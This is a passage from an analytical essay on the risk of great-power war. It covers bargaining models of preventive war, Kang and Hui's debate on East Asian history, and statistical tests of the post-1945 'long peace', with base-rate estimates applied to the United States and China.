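The 0.056 threshold depends heavily on how much the declining state cares about the future. If it cares more, with δ = 0.97, the threshold falls to about 0.015, and a yearly loss of 0.02 would cause a war. More patient states are more likely to fight in this model, because one year of generous concessions means little to them compared with many years of a worse settlement.

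Bargaining strength matters even more. In the example, the rising state sets the terms, so it keeps all the gains from avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. If the rising state would also lose 0.2 a year by fighting, the declining state can get *p* − Δ + 0.2 after the shift, and it fights only if Δ exceeds about 0.46. Powell's general rule is that bargaining must break down when the shift in one period is larger than the two sides' total gain from peace. When Δ is between 0.056 and 0.46, war or peace in the model therefore depends on which state sets the terms, and a forecaster can seldom know that.

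The model also assumes that the rising state can pay only out of this year's prize. If it could borrow, it might raise the missing 0.4 and repay the loan from later gains. At an interest rate of 11 per cent, which matches δ = 0.9, the loan would cost about 0.044 a year out of the 0.6 the state would receive from next year on. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model and finds that the chance of war depends on the kind of power shift and the conditions for borrowing. But lenders may hesitate to finance a state that is close to war, and money would probably not settle a dispute over Taiwan.

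Other assumptions are just as strong: each state acts as one person, no allies join in, both sides know how fast power is shifting, and a war settles the matter for good. Powell relaxes the first and shows that leaders may fight if victory would help them stay in office, even when their country would gain more from a settlement.

The model still helps to judge which shifts in power could be dangerous. Suppose a state's chance of victory equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If a challenger gains on the leader by 3 per cent a year, a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning sees that chance fall by only about 0.006 in a year. Even a gain of 20 per cent a year lowers it by only 0.04, below the threshold of 0.056. Ordinary economic growth is therefore unlikely to cause a preventive war unless small differences in strength have large effects on the battlefield. A new weapon or a breakthrough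 in military AI might shift the odds much faster.

### When a government cannot tell whether its rival is arming

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) agree that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. Governments choose whether to invest, so the threat of a preventive attack should deter them and keep the peace if rivals can see what they are doing. A government that can hide the work may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can react. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

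In the worked example, even a small suspicion could lead to an attack. Suppose the rising state may be secretly building a weapon that would cut the declining state's chance of victory by 0.4 next year. The declining state's expected loss passes 0.056 once it thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that the weapon exists. A government that put the chance at 15 per cent would attack, even though there would be no weapon in 85 of 100 such cases. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

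Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, governments estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. The model still produces some wars, but fewer than models in which everyone foresees the shift. A government that does not see a shift coming has no reason to attack beforehand, and once the shift has happened, an attack can no longer prevent it.

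These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government has little reason to attack this year over a noisy economic trend, but much more reason over a secret project that might suddenly succeed, especially if the rival cannot prove that no such project exists. Inspections and other forms of openness reduce the danger from secret projects, but they could also reveal an alarming shift that the other side had not noticed.

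### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state could also reassure its rival by limiting its own strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models states that bargain over weapons and other sources of power as well as over the prize. In this model, even a large and fast shift in power never leads to war, because the rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable.

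Governments have made deals of this kind. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 before they could strengthen its position, and in 1987 it and the United States agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. On 30 July 1914, France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, but this did not prevent the war.

Chadefaux identifies three obstacles to such deals. First, a state that disarms to reassure one rival may expose itself to another. Second, leaders may face opposition at home. Third, many sources of power are also sources of wealth, so giving them up would also mean giving up wealth. The third obstacle is the most serious for the United States and China. China could agree to limit its missiles, but it is very unlikely to agree to limit its economic growth, and the computer chips that train military AI are also used in civilian industry.

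Territory can be a source of power too. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) finds that a state will usually make concessions even when they help its rival demand more later. In his model, one state takes territory in small slices, and the other accepts each loss because fighting over it would do it more harm. The concessions stop at a stable division if land adds only a little to military strength, but if it adds a lot, the weaker state may gradually disappear without a war.

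War becomes possible when gaining a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, sharply raises a state's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, any jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell objects that this result holds only because patience makes the losses from war almost negligible. If war instead destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25 to guarantee fighting, and few places would change it that much. Chadefaux adds that the slices may also fail to keep the peace if one state values the future more than the other. Taiwan could be an exception to Powell's point if controlling the island greatly improved China's naval position, but that is a military judgement outside the scope of the models.

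### Statistical tests and Copeland's case histories

The theory is hard to test because it concerns the shifts in power that leaders expect, while datasets record only the power that states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. When the expected chance of winning a future war rose for one state in a pair, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

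This supports the theory on an important point, since it suggests that the declining side attacks, whereas Organski expected the challenger to. But a statistical forecast can differ a lot from what leaders believed at the time. The result also cannot show that a commitment problem was the reason, because a declining state that simply feared invasion would behave the same way.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues from history that the state most likely to start a major war is one that has the strongest army but expects a deep decline it cannot stop. If there are several great powers, that state needs a clear lead over each of the others before it attacks, because it may have to fight a coalition, but if there are only two, a state that is merely equal to its rival might attack. On this account, the United States would be the more dangerous party if it expected China to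 overtake it for good, and China would be the more dangerous one if it expected a lasting American advantage in military technology.

Many historians have seen preventive motives in past wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But Levy thinks preventive fears are rarely enough by themselves to cause war.

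Studies of wars that happened cannot settle this disagreement, because declining states have often felt the same fear and stayed at peace. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, and wondered whether the duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. The United States did not start one. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate motive for war: deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying to defeat it once. This motive could matter in a long arms race even if neither side was gaining on the other.

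### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany in 1914 is the best-known case of preventive thinking by a great power. Fear of Russia's military growth, which Allison also stresses, reached the top of the German government. According to Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow, Chief of the General Staff Helmuth von Moltke urged him that spring to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. In July, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was gloomy about Russia's growing strength, according to the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler.

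The commitment problem fits this situation well. Fearon notes that even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its Slav allies threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war while it was still weak, but the promise was not worth making because it plainly could not be enforced.

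Historians have questioned how much this explains. Jagow wrote his account after the war, and some scholars suspect that Riezler later rewrote his entries for July 1914. Moltke had also called for war in December 1912, but Germany did not go to war then. Nor did it attack in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had left Russia nearly helpless. A fear that lasted for years cannot alone explain why war came in the summer of 1914.

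Historians also disagree about what German leaders wanted. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that they had sought a war of expansion. Copeland thinks they deliberately steered the July crisis towards a major war because they feared Russia's rise, though few historians go that far. Fearon points to evidence that they initially hoped Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war but probably did not cause one by itself. If he is right, a fast shift in power is most dangerous when something else has already caused a crisis, so a forecaster would need to estimate how often such crises occur as well as how fast power is shifting.

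Russia's behaviour is harder for the theory to explain. *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (Levy and Mulligan, 2017) examines this side of the case. A rising state gains the most by waiting, so Russia had good reason to give way in July 1914 and negotiate again from a stronger position a few years later. The rising state in the worked example would hand over the whole prize for a year to avoid being attacked, but Russia would not abandon Serbia. It had already given way in 1909, when it accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia under German pressure. In 1914 its ministers thought that a second retreat would ruin Russia's standing in the Balkans and invite further demands, and they advised the tsar to mobilize.

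## The record outside Europe: rising powers without wars of transition

Bargaining theorists take most of their examples from European wars, as Organski and Modelski did, and only two of Allison's sixteen rivalries involve an East Asian state. David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, and Xinru Ma, a researcher at Stanford, think this has distorted the debate. In a 2018 article, "Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia", and in *Beyond Power Transitions* (Ma and Kang, 2024), they argue that power transition theory describes Europe and scholars have mistaken it for a general law. According to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, Kang thinks European cases have created an "outsized expectation" that a power transition in East Asia would lead to war.

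### A region with one giant

By about the year 1000, China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam all had settled governments whose officials could read Chinese. China was far larger than the other three. In Europe, several states of similar strength fought over small advantages, but Kang argues that China's neighbours had to find a way to live with a state they could not match.

They did so through the tribute system, in which a weaker state sent missions to the Chinese court and acknowledged its lower rank. In return, the emperor recognized its king as the legitimate ruler and let him govern as he liked. Vietnam sent 74 missions to the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), or one every 3.7 years. Ma and Kang call the shared understanding of who ranked where a "common conjecture" and think it restored stability after wars and changes of dynasty.

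Their other main claim is that East Asian powers usually fell from within. They studied 1,500 years of history and found that almost every regime change before the twentieth century began with an internal challenge. CISAC's *Beyond Power Transitions* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Ma concluded that the threat of a transition war between the United States and China is lower than many people think. But a dynasty's fall to rebels is a change of government, so the frequency of such falls is weak evidence of how often rising states fought ruling ones.

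### Counting wars from 1368 to 1841

Kang and several co-authors have built a dataset to support the argument. *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu 2016) describes more than 1,100 entries from Chinese and Korean sources and attributes the region's stability to cultural consensus more than to China's material power. *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (Kang 2014) gives the full counts for an earlier version, which Kang compiled mainly from two modern chronologies of the old court annals. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues 2018) added a nineteenth-century Vietnamese court history to the sources. The table shows the number of incidents of each kind, except a few that fit none of the columns.

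| Records | All incidents | War between states | Frontier clashes | Pirate raids | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1368–1841 | 813 | 26 | 244 | 61 | 464 |
| Korea, 1392–1841 | 327 | 175 | 35 | 110 | 7 |
| Vietnam, 1365–1789 | 279 | 69 | 18 | – | 189 |

The Chinese and Vietnamese figures fit Kang's account, since most of the violence was internal and most of China's foreign fighting was against peoples of the Central Asian steppe. The Korean figures look very different because more than half the entries are battles from one Japanese and two Manchu invasions. An incident can be anything from a skirmish to a major battle, so the totals depend heavily on how much detail the chroniclers recorded.

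The researchers could not use the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, because the annals rarely give casualties. They counted an episode as a war if it looked like an attempt at conquest or a major mobilization, which they admit is sometimes hard to judge. Even the simplest totals are uncertain, since the text of the 2018 article gives 27 years in which Vietnam was at war with other states, while its table gives 39.

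Counting whole wars gives a clearer result. Kang finds only two among the four states in 474 years: China's occupation of Vietnam (1407–28) and Japan's invasion of Korea (1592–98). Victoria Hui, a political scientist at Notre Dame, disputes this in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (2017). She points out that Kang's list of major wars omits China's invasion of Vietnam in 1788, which Kang's own team later coded as a war. She also objects that the Manchus count as nomads when they invade Korea in 1627 and 1637, but as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang after taking over China.

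These decisions greatly affect the rate. The four states form six pairs, or 2,844 dyad-years. War began between a pair four times, including the 1788 invasion and counting Japan's war in the 1590s twice because it fought both Korea and China. That is about 14 times per 10,000 dyad-years, roughly a ninth of the 1.3 per cent a year that Houweling and Siccama's data imply for great powers that were not overtaking each other. If the Manchus count as a fifth state from 1616 until they took Beijing in 1644, their wars with China and Korea raise the rate to about 24 per 10,000. Even at that rate, relations among these states were unusually peaceful.

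Early modern China fought foreign wars in 56 per cent of years, slightly more than England (53 per cent) or France (52 per cent), according to an estimate by the economic historian Philip Hoffman quoted in Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State*. The figure is consistent with Kang's claim, which covers only China's relations with Korea, Japan and Vietnam. But a forecast based only on those relations would omit the steppe, where China's most dangerous challengers arose.

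### The Imjin War, 1592–1598

Toyotomi Hideyoshi had just united Japan after a century of civil war when he ordered Korea to let his army through to attack China. Korea refused. About 160,000 Japanese troops landed in 1592 and took Seoul in under three weeks. China sent an army, and the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin cut Japan's supply lines at sea. The Japanese withdrew after Hideyoshi died in 1598.

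Hideyoshi's war was not a power transition by Organski's definition, because China was several times larger than Japan and Japan never approached parity. In ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, Kang says there is almost no evidence that Hideyoshi compared Japan's strength with China's. He suggests that Hideyoshi was motivated by vanity and a wish to keep Japan's newly subdued lords busy abroad, neither of which fits a preventive war.

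But Hideyoshi was certainly dissatisfied with China's place at the top, and the war might well qualify under Allison's looser definition. Japan's power had grown suddenly, and it attacked an ally of China, the region's leading state, to conquer China itself.

### The fall of the Ming, 1618–1644

The Manchus, a people from what is now northeastern China, attacked the Ming in 1618. In April 1644 a Chinese rebel army captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. A Ming general then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels. The Manchus took Beijing for their own dynasty, the Qing, and spent about four more decades conquering the rest of the country.

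Kang told ChinaTalk that the Ming collapsed mainly for internal reasons, and rebels, not Manchus, did overthrow the emperor. But the Ming had been fighting the Manchus for 26 years by then, and the taxes they raised for that war helped cause the rebellions. Hui traces the weakness back to the 1590s, when defending Korea cost the Ming about two years' revenue. She thinks this left them too exhausted to stop the Manchus.

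The Manchus were a rising power that fought the ruling power and replaced it, so this is a more literal power transition than most of those on Allison's list. It would still fail Organski's test because the Manchus were vastly outnumbered, and an index built on population and output would have shown no danger in 1618.

Kang makes a similar argument about the Mongols, who numbered perhaps a million when they conquered a Song dynasty with some 50 million subjects. Song leaders were so set on recovering lost northern territory that they tried to ally with the Mongols. These mistakes may explain why the Song lost, but the case still counts as a war in a base rate for transitions, because the Mongols and the Song fought for more than forty years.

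### Culture or Chinese strength?

Kang's interviewers at ChinaTalk suggested a simpler reason for the peace, which was that China was too strong for any of its neighbours to challenge. Kang agrees that the region had one dominant power, but thinks shared expectations, rather than strength, kept relations stable.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether accepted rank brought peace between China and Vietnam, because the data include no period when the two countries lacked such an arrangement. The long peace is evidence against balance-of-power theory, which predicts that weak states will unite against a much stronger one. It is consistent with the theory of Organski, who expected peace when the leading state was far ahead.

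Hui gives more credit to Vietnamese and Korean resistance. Vietnamese forces drove out invaders from the Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties. After each defeat, the Chinese court tended to decide that conquest was not worth the effort, and the Vietnamese ruler made retreat easier by sending tribute. Le Loi, for example, forced 86,000 Ming troops to leave in 1427 and promptly acknowledged the emperor's superior rank. Yunnan, on Vietnam's border, had also been independent for centuries, but it never regained the strength to resist after the Mongols conquered it in 1253, and the Ming absorbed it.

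In bargaining terms, tribute was then a minor concession that let both sides settle once war had shown what each could do. This explains Vietnam's relations with China better than cultural harmony does. Its shared culture with China also made Vietnam better at war, because its Chinese-style bureaucracy could raise and supply large armies. Vietnam used them to conquer Champa, its weaker southern neighbour, so unequal power did not always bring peace.

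Kang's best evidence is from Korea. Chinese troops controlled the peninsula in 1598 and could have annexed it, but they went home within about a year, even though the Koreans wanted them to stay. Hui replies that the Ming could not afford an occupation. Both explanations are plausible, and the withdrawal alone cannot show which mattered more.

Japan is a harder case for the cultural explanation. It stayed outside the tribute system for most of this period, yet it fought no war with China for almost three centuries after 1598. The sea and Japan's policy of isolation probably did more to keep that peace than any agreement about rank. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) dates the peace among the four countries from 1598 to 1894, from the end of one major war to the start of another. Almost any region would look fairly peaceful between dates chosen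 that way.

The war of 1894 came after Japan had industrialized and could at last challenge China. Kang answers that Japan never matched China's overall strength and was mainly trying to survive among Western empires. The history of the four states can't show that power transitions are safe, because if Kang is right they never went through one, and if he is wrong the one they went through led to war.

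Kang also sees no sign today that growing power has led China to want more than its long-standing claims, and he doubts that it would move on from Taiwan to Vietnam or the Philippines. Even if he is right, that is limited comfort, because Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war with the United States.

### Ancient China, West Asia and India

The Chinese unity that Kang takes as his starting point was the result of centuries of war between rival states. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui counts 256 wars involving at least one great power in China between 656 and 221 BCE. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried and failed to dominate the others.

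The state of Qin succeeded, conquering all its rivals by 221 BCE. Before 356 BCE it had been one of the weaker great powers and had mostly defended itself, starting only 7 per cent of these wars. Then it introduced conscription, appointed officials on merit and taxed households directly. From 356 BCE on, it started 54 per cent of the wars, and it won 47 of the 51 it started. Its rivals formed alliances against it only eight times, partly because they were busy attacking one another, and Qin bribed officials to break alliances up.

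This supports Organski on two points. Qin grew strong mainly through internal reform, and it became aggressive as it rose. But Qin kept fighting after it had passed its rivals, so the danger lasted much longer than the period of parity.

Other ancient systems followed a similar path. In West Asia, Assyria defeated a series of coalitions and dominated the region by the seventh century BCE, until the Babylonians and the Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BCE. In northern India, the kingdom of Magadha conquered its neighbours one by one and became the core of the Maurya Empire. The emperor Ashoka recorded in an inscription that 100,000 people died in his conquest of Kalinga.

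William Wohlforth and eight co-authors, including Kang and Hui, compared systems like these in "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance, because threatened states often failed to cooperate or to copy the reforms that had made a conqueror strong. Dominance lasted where the conqueror could govern what it had taken, and balance survived more easily where new states could join the system from outside. Europe's repeated success in stopping would-be conquerors was therefore unusual. The study did not measure how often power transitions led to war, so it provides no alternative to Allison's figure of 75 per cent.

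### Can a worldwide rate be calculated?

Kang and Ma's cases do not lower Allison's figure, though their argument might seem to. The figure stays at 12 of 16 if the Mongol conquest of the Song, Hideyoshi's invasion and the Manchu conquest were not power transitions, and rises to 15 of 19, or 79 per cent, if all three were. Adding Qin would make it 16 of 20, and it would then take twelve more peaceful transitions to bring the share that ended in war down to half.

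Some peaceful transitions surely exist, but they are much harder to find because chroniclers recorded invasions and rebellions and had little reason to note when one kingdom peacefully outgrew another. The best-documented peace between near-equals in East Asia began in 1005, when the Song agreed to pay the Liao, a northern empire, silver and silk every year. The peace lasted more than a century, but neither side was overtaking the other, so it would not count as a peaceful transition. The Song broke it when they joined a new rising power, the Jurchen, against the Liao. The Jurchen destroyed the Liao and then seized northern China from the Song.

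For ancient India, the evidence is too thin even to list all the wars. Comparisons between regions also depend on what counts as a state. Anderson has catalogued 2,889 battles within Japan between 1467 and 1600, when regional lords ran their own armies and foreign policies. These were all internal conflicts if Japan is treated as one country, but if the lords are treated as states, sixteenth-century East Asia was extremely warlike. According to Broadstreet, Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average between 1000 and 1799, compared with 1.5 in China, so much of the fighting that counts as interstate war in Europe would have counted as rebellion in China.

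A forecaster can therefore estimate how often wars began among a few well-documented states, but not what share of the world's power transitions ended in war. The cases from outside Europe make it harder to treat any single percentage as a law of history, but they do not justify replacing 75 per cent with a lower number.

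## The nuclear peace: whether the old war rates still apply

Most of the wars behind Allison's figure and Organski's theory began before 1945, and the two later rivalries on Allison's list stayed peaceful. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since the Second World War the "long peace". A structural break is a lasting change after which older data no longer predict the rate of an event. If such a break has lowered the risk of great-power war, forecasts based on the old rates would overestimate the danger. Nuclear weapons are the most commonly proposed cause, but some statisticians think the peace could still be luck.

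### Punishment without victory

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how nuclear weapons had changed war. For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the cities behind it. A nuclear missile can destroy a city on the first day of a war, and a government can still launch one after its army has lost.

The risk of nuclear retaliation weakens a challenger's reason to fight at parity. In the earlier invented example of Organski's challenger, fighting at parity brought an expected gain of 20. If the challenger also sees a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which it values at −1,000, that gain becomes an expected loss of 30. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that deterrence works even when retaliation is unlikely. Leaders can hardly misjudge what a nuclear war would do to them, though they often misjudge how a conventional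 campaign will go.

The argument requires a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of them on the ground and shoot down half of the rest. Each warhead then has a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker could destroy 99 per cent and shoot down 90 per cent of the rest, its chance of escaping unharmed would rise to 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, which overstates the defender's chance of retaliating, since an attack on its command system could disable many warheads at once.

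Robert Jervis concluded in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, a larger arsenal adds little. The few nuclear crises on record fit this view. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. find that states with an assured second strike got their way more often, but that having more weapons gave no reliable advantage. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

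Nuclear weapons also deter some attacks better than others. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 explicit threats, argues that nuclear threats are credible in self-defence but not for seizing territory, because a state trying to seize territory rarely has its survival at stake. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not threaten American cities, so an American threat to risk those cities for the island is less believable than a threat to retaliate if they were attacked.

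### Other explanations for the peace

The political scientist John Mueller thinks nuclear weapons made little difference. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he argued that rich countries had come to see war with one another as repulsive and futile, much as they had earlier turned against duelling and slavery. He thought the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter both superpowers. But the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller blames the Second largely on Hitler, which implies that one determined leader can override that aversion to war.

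Trade cannot explain the Cold War peace, because the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little. It might matter more for the United States and China, but the evidence is weak. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran an earlier study of trade and military disputes, this time with war as the outcome, and found that trade had no significant effect.

American dominance is another possible explanation. The late Ohio State political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that the rate at which states started conflicts roughly quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes the finding from his book *Only the Dead* (2019). *Trends in International Warfare*, a page from his research group, connects such changes to the international order of the time.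 The fall came around 1990, far too late for the invention of nuclear weapons to explain it, and American dominance fits the timing better. However, his rates cover all states, most of which never had nuclear weapons.

These explanations imply different forecasts. If American dominance kept the peace, China's growth is weakening that peace. If trade kept it, tariffs and chip controls are weakening it. If secure second-strike forces kept it, it would survive the loss of both dominance and trade. The war in Ukraine is a partial test. Russia's 2022 invasion showed that the norm against conquest is weaker than many had hoped, but Russia and the United States have still avoided fighting each other directly, as Waltz would have expected.

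### When the peace began

American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War until July 1953. About 34,000 Americans died in battle, and China puts its own dead at nearly 200,000. Correlates of War lists China as a major power from 1950, so by its coding the peace between great powers began in 1953 and has lasted 73 years. Popular accounts usually date the peace from 1945, which leaves out the Korean War and gives 81 years. National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*, for example, states that there has been no war between great powers since the Second World War.

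One could reasonably argue that China in 1950 was too poor to be a great power. But it is inconsistent to count the Korean War among the wars of overtaking powers, as Houweling and Siccama do, and also date the start of the peace to 1945.

The Korean War is evidence against the claim that great powers stopped fighting after 1945. It is weaker evidence about mutual deterrence, because China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, but the American nuclear arsenal still failed to keep China out of the war. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American pilots over Korea, after the first Soviet nuclear test but before the Soviet Union could reliably strike American cities.

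Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counted two cases, the Chinese–Soviet border clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war of 1999. In the Kargil war, Pakistan secretly moved troops onto mountain positions in Indian-held Kashmir, and India spent weeks driving them out. Unlike the 1969 clashes, this war passed the threshold of 1,000 deaths. The count is now out of date, because India and Pakistan exchanged air strikes in 2019 and fought again in 2025.

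The 2025 fighting was one of eight conflicts between states that year, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). That was the most since the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records began in 1946. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) puts the previous year's total at four. But Uppsala's threshold is only 25 deaths a year, and none of the eight was fought directly between two great powers. The strongest claim the whole record supports is that no two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought a war that killed 1,000 soldiers.

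### How likely is a gap this long?

If wars begin at random at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of none in *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is 0.98⁸¹, or about 19 per cent, so the absence of a third world war is not very surprising.

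Wars between great powers used to be more common. By the Correlates of War rules, there were nine between 1816 and 1945: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 in Europe, the Russo-Japanese War, two Soviet–Japanese border wars in 1938 and 1939, and the two world wars. That works out to about a 7 per cent chance of a new war each year. The table compares this rate with the more recent one. The last column shows how long a peace would have to last before its probability under the old rate fell to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

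| What counts as a war | Old yearly rate | Chance of no war, 1945–2026 | Chance of no war, 1953–2026 | Years of peace needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic wars (Braumoeller) | 2% | 19% | 23% | 148 |
| Great-power wars | 6.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 42 |
| Bursts of great-power wars | 2.3% | 15% | 18% | 128 |

The nine wars came in three bursts (1853–71, 1904–14 and 1938–39), with gaps of more than thirty years before the Crimean War and before the Russo-Japanese War. The middle row treats the wars as independent. On that assumption, 73 years of peace would be a 1-in-200 event at the old rate, so the rate looks clearly wrong. The last row counts each burst as one event, which makes the present gap look much less unusual.

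A forecaster who thinks great-power wars trigger one another would need to see peace until about 2081 before rejecting the old rate, or until about 2093 for systemic wars. The current peace is nearly twice as long as the longest one between 1815 and 1945, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the rate has changed.

### Testing for a break

Most published tests use every war between states, not just those between great powers. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) restates results that Clauset first published in *Science Advances* in 2018. He tested a model by the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars begin at random at a constant rate and their death tolls follow a power law. Under a power law, huge events are rare but much more common than most people would expect. Clauset's estimates imply that about 30 per cent of wars that kill at least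 10,000 soldiers would go on to kill at least 100,000.

Clauset studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He then simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 per cent of them had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the post-1940 pattern would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to be statistically significant. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, he puts that figure at 100 to 140 years and adds that a model with information on who fought, where and why might reduce it.

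The 62 per cent figure makes luck look more plausible than it should, because it is the chance of a peaceful stretch anywhere in 181 years, and people who credit nuclear weapons have a particular stretch in mind. If Clauset's 24 large wars had fallen at random across the whole period, the chance of five or fewer after 1940 would have been only about 10 per cent. Scholars also did not pick the starting point purely in hindsight, since the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars.

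Clauset also points out that a steady worldwide rate can hide opposite trends. War became rarer among European powers after 1945 and more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. A test of all wars could therefore miss a change among the great powers, which is the change that matters for the United States and China.

Several other scholars side with Clauset. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined the deadliest conflicts of the past two thousand years and argued that the gaps between them are so long that seventy quiet years are not evidence that war has declined. Braumoeller found no downward trend in the deadliness of war. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) tested the sizes of wars from 1816 to 2007 and found that they had not grown more severe despite rapid population growth.

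Others have found a break. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the death tolls of all 95 wars, not just the largest, and concluded that the most likely date for a fall was 1950. They are much more confident that a fall occurred than they are about its date. An earlier version of their work, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the fall in 1965, and Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that it could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

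Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, with others around 1830, 1910 and 1994. Nuclear weapons can't explain the changes around 1830 and 1910, so something else may have caused the one around 1950 too. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) proposes to date the break by combining data on battle deaths with counts of words in millions of books, though writing about war is indirect evidence of how often people fight.

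These tests detect a fall in deaths per war, not in the chance of war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine explains part of the fall, because soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. A break in 1950 therefore doesn't, by itself, give forecasters a reason to lower the yearly chance that a war begins.

### Pairs of nuclear states

Comparing pairs of states seems a more direct way to measure the effect of nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war dropped by a factor of about 2.7 million when both states had nuclear weapons, and rose when only one did. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (Bell and Miller 2013) traced the absurdly large drop to a computational error. Their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller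 2015), found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

The raw counts show why the two studies could differ so much. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports that Rauchhaus's data contain no wars in 805 dyad-years between nuclear states and 62 in about 454,800 other dyad-years. At the other pairs' rate, 805 dyad-years would produce only 0.11 wars on average, so the chance of seeing none would be 90 per cent even if nuclear weapons had no effect. One standard correction for an empty category in effect adds half a war to each group. Nuclear pairs then look several times more likely to go to war than the rest, because half a war adds a lot to the rate over 805 dyad-years and almost nothing over 454,800.

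The result depends heavily on which war rate is used for comparison. Houweling and Siccama's data imply a rate of 1.3 per cent a year for pairs of great powers in which neither was overtaking the other. At that rate, 805 dyad-years would produce about ten wars, and the chance of none would be roughly 1 in 35,000.

Neither comparison is fair. Most pairs of states would never fight anyway, and many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, of which 25 had no military disputes at all. The absence of wars alone rules out only average risks above about 0.4 per cent a year, or 0.6 per cent if Kargil counts as one war. That average would understate the risk for rivals such as the United States and China.

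### Peace at the top, fighting below

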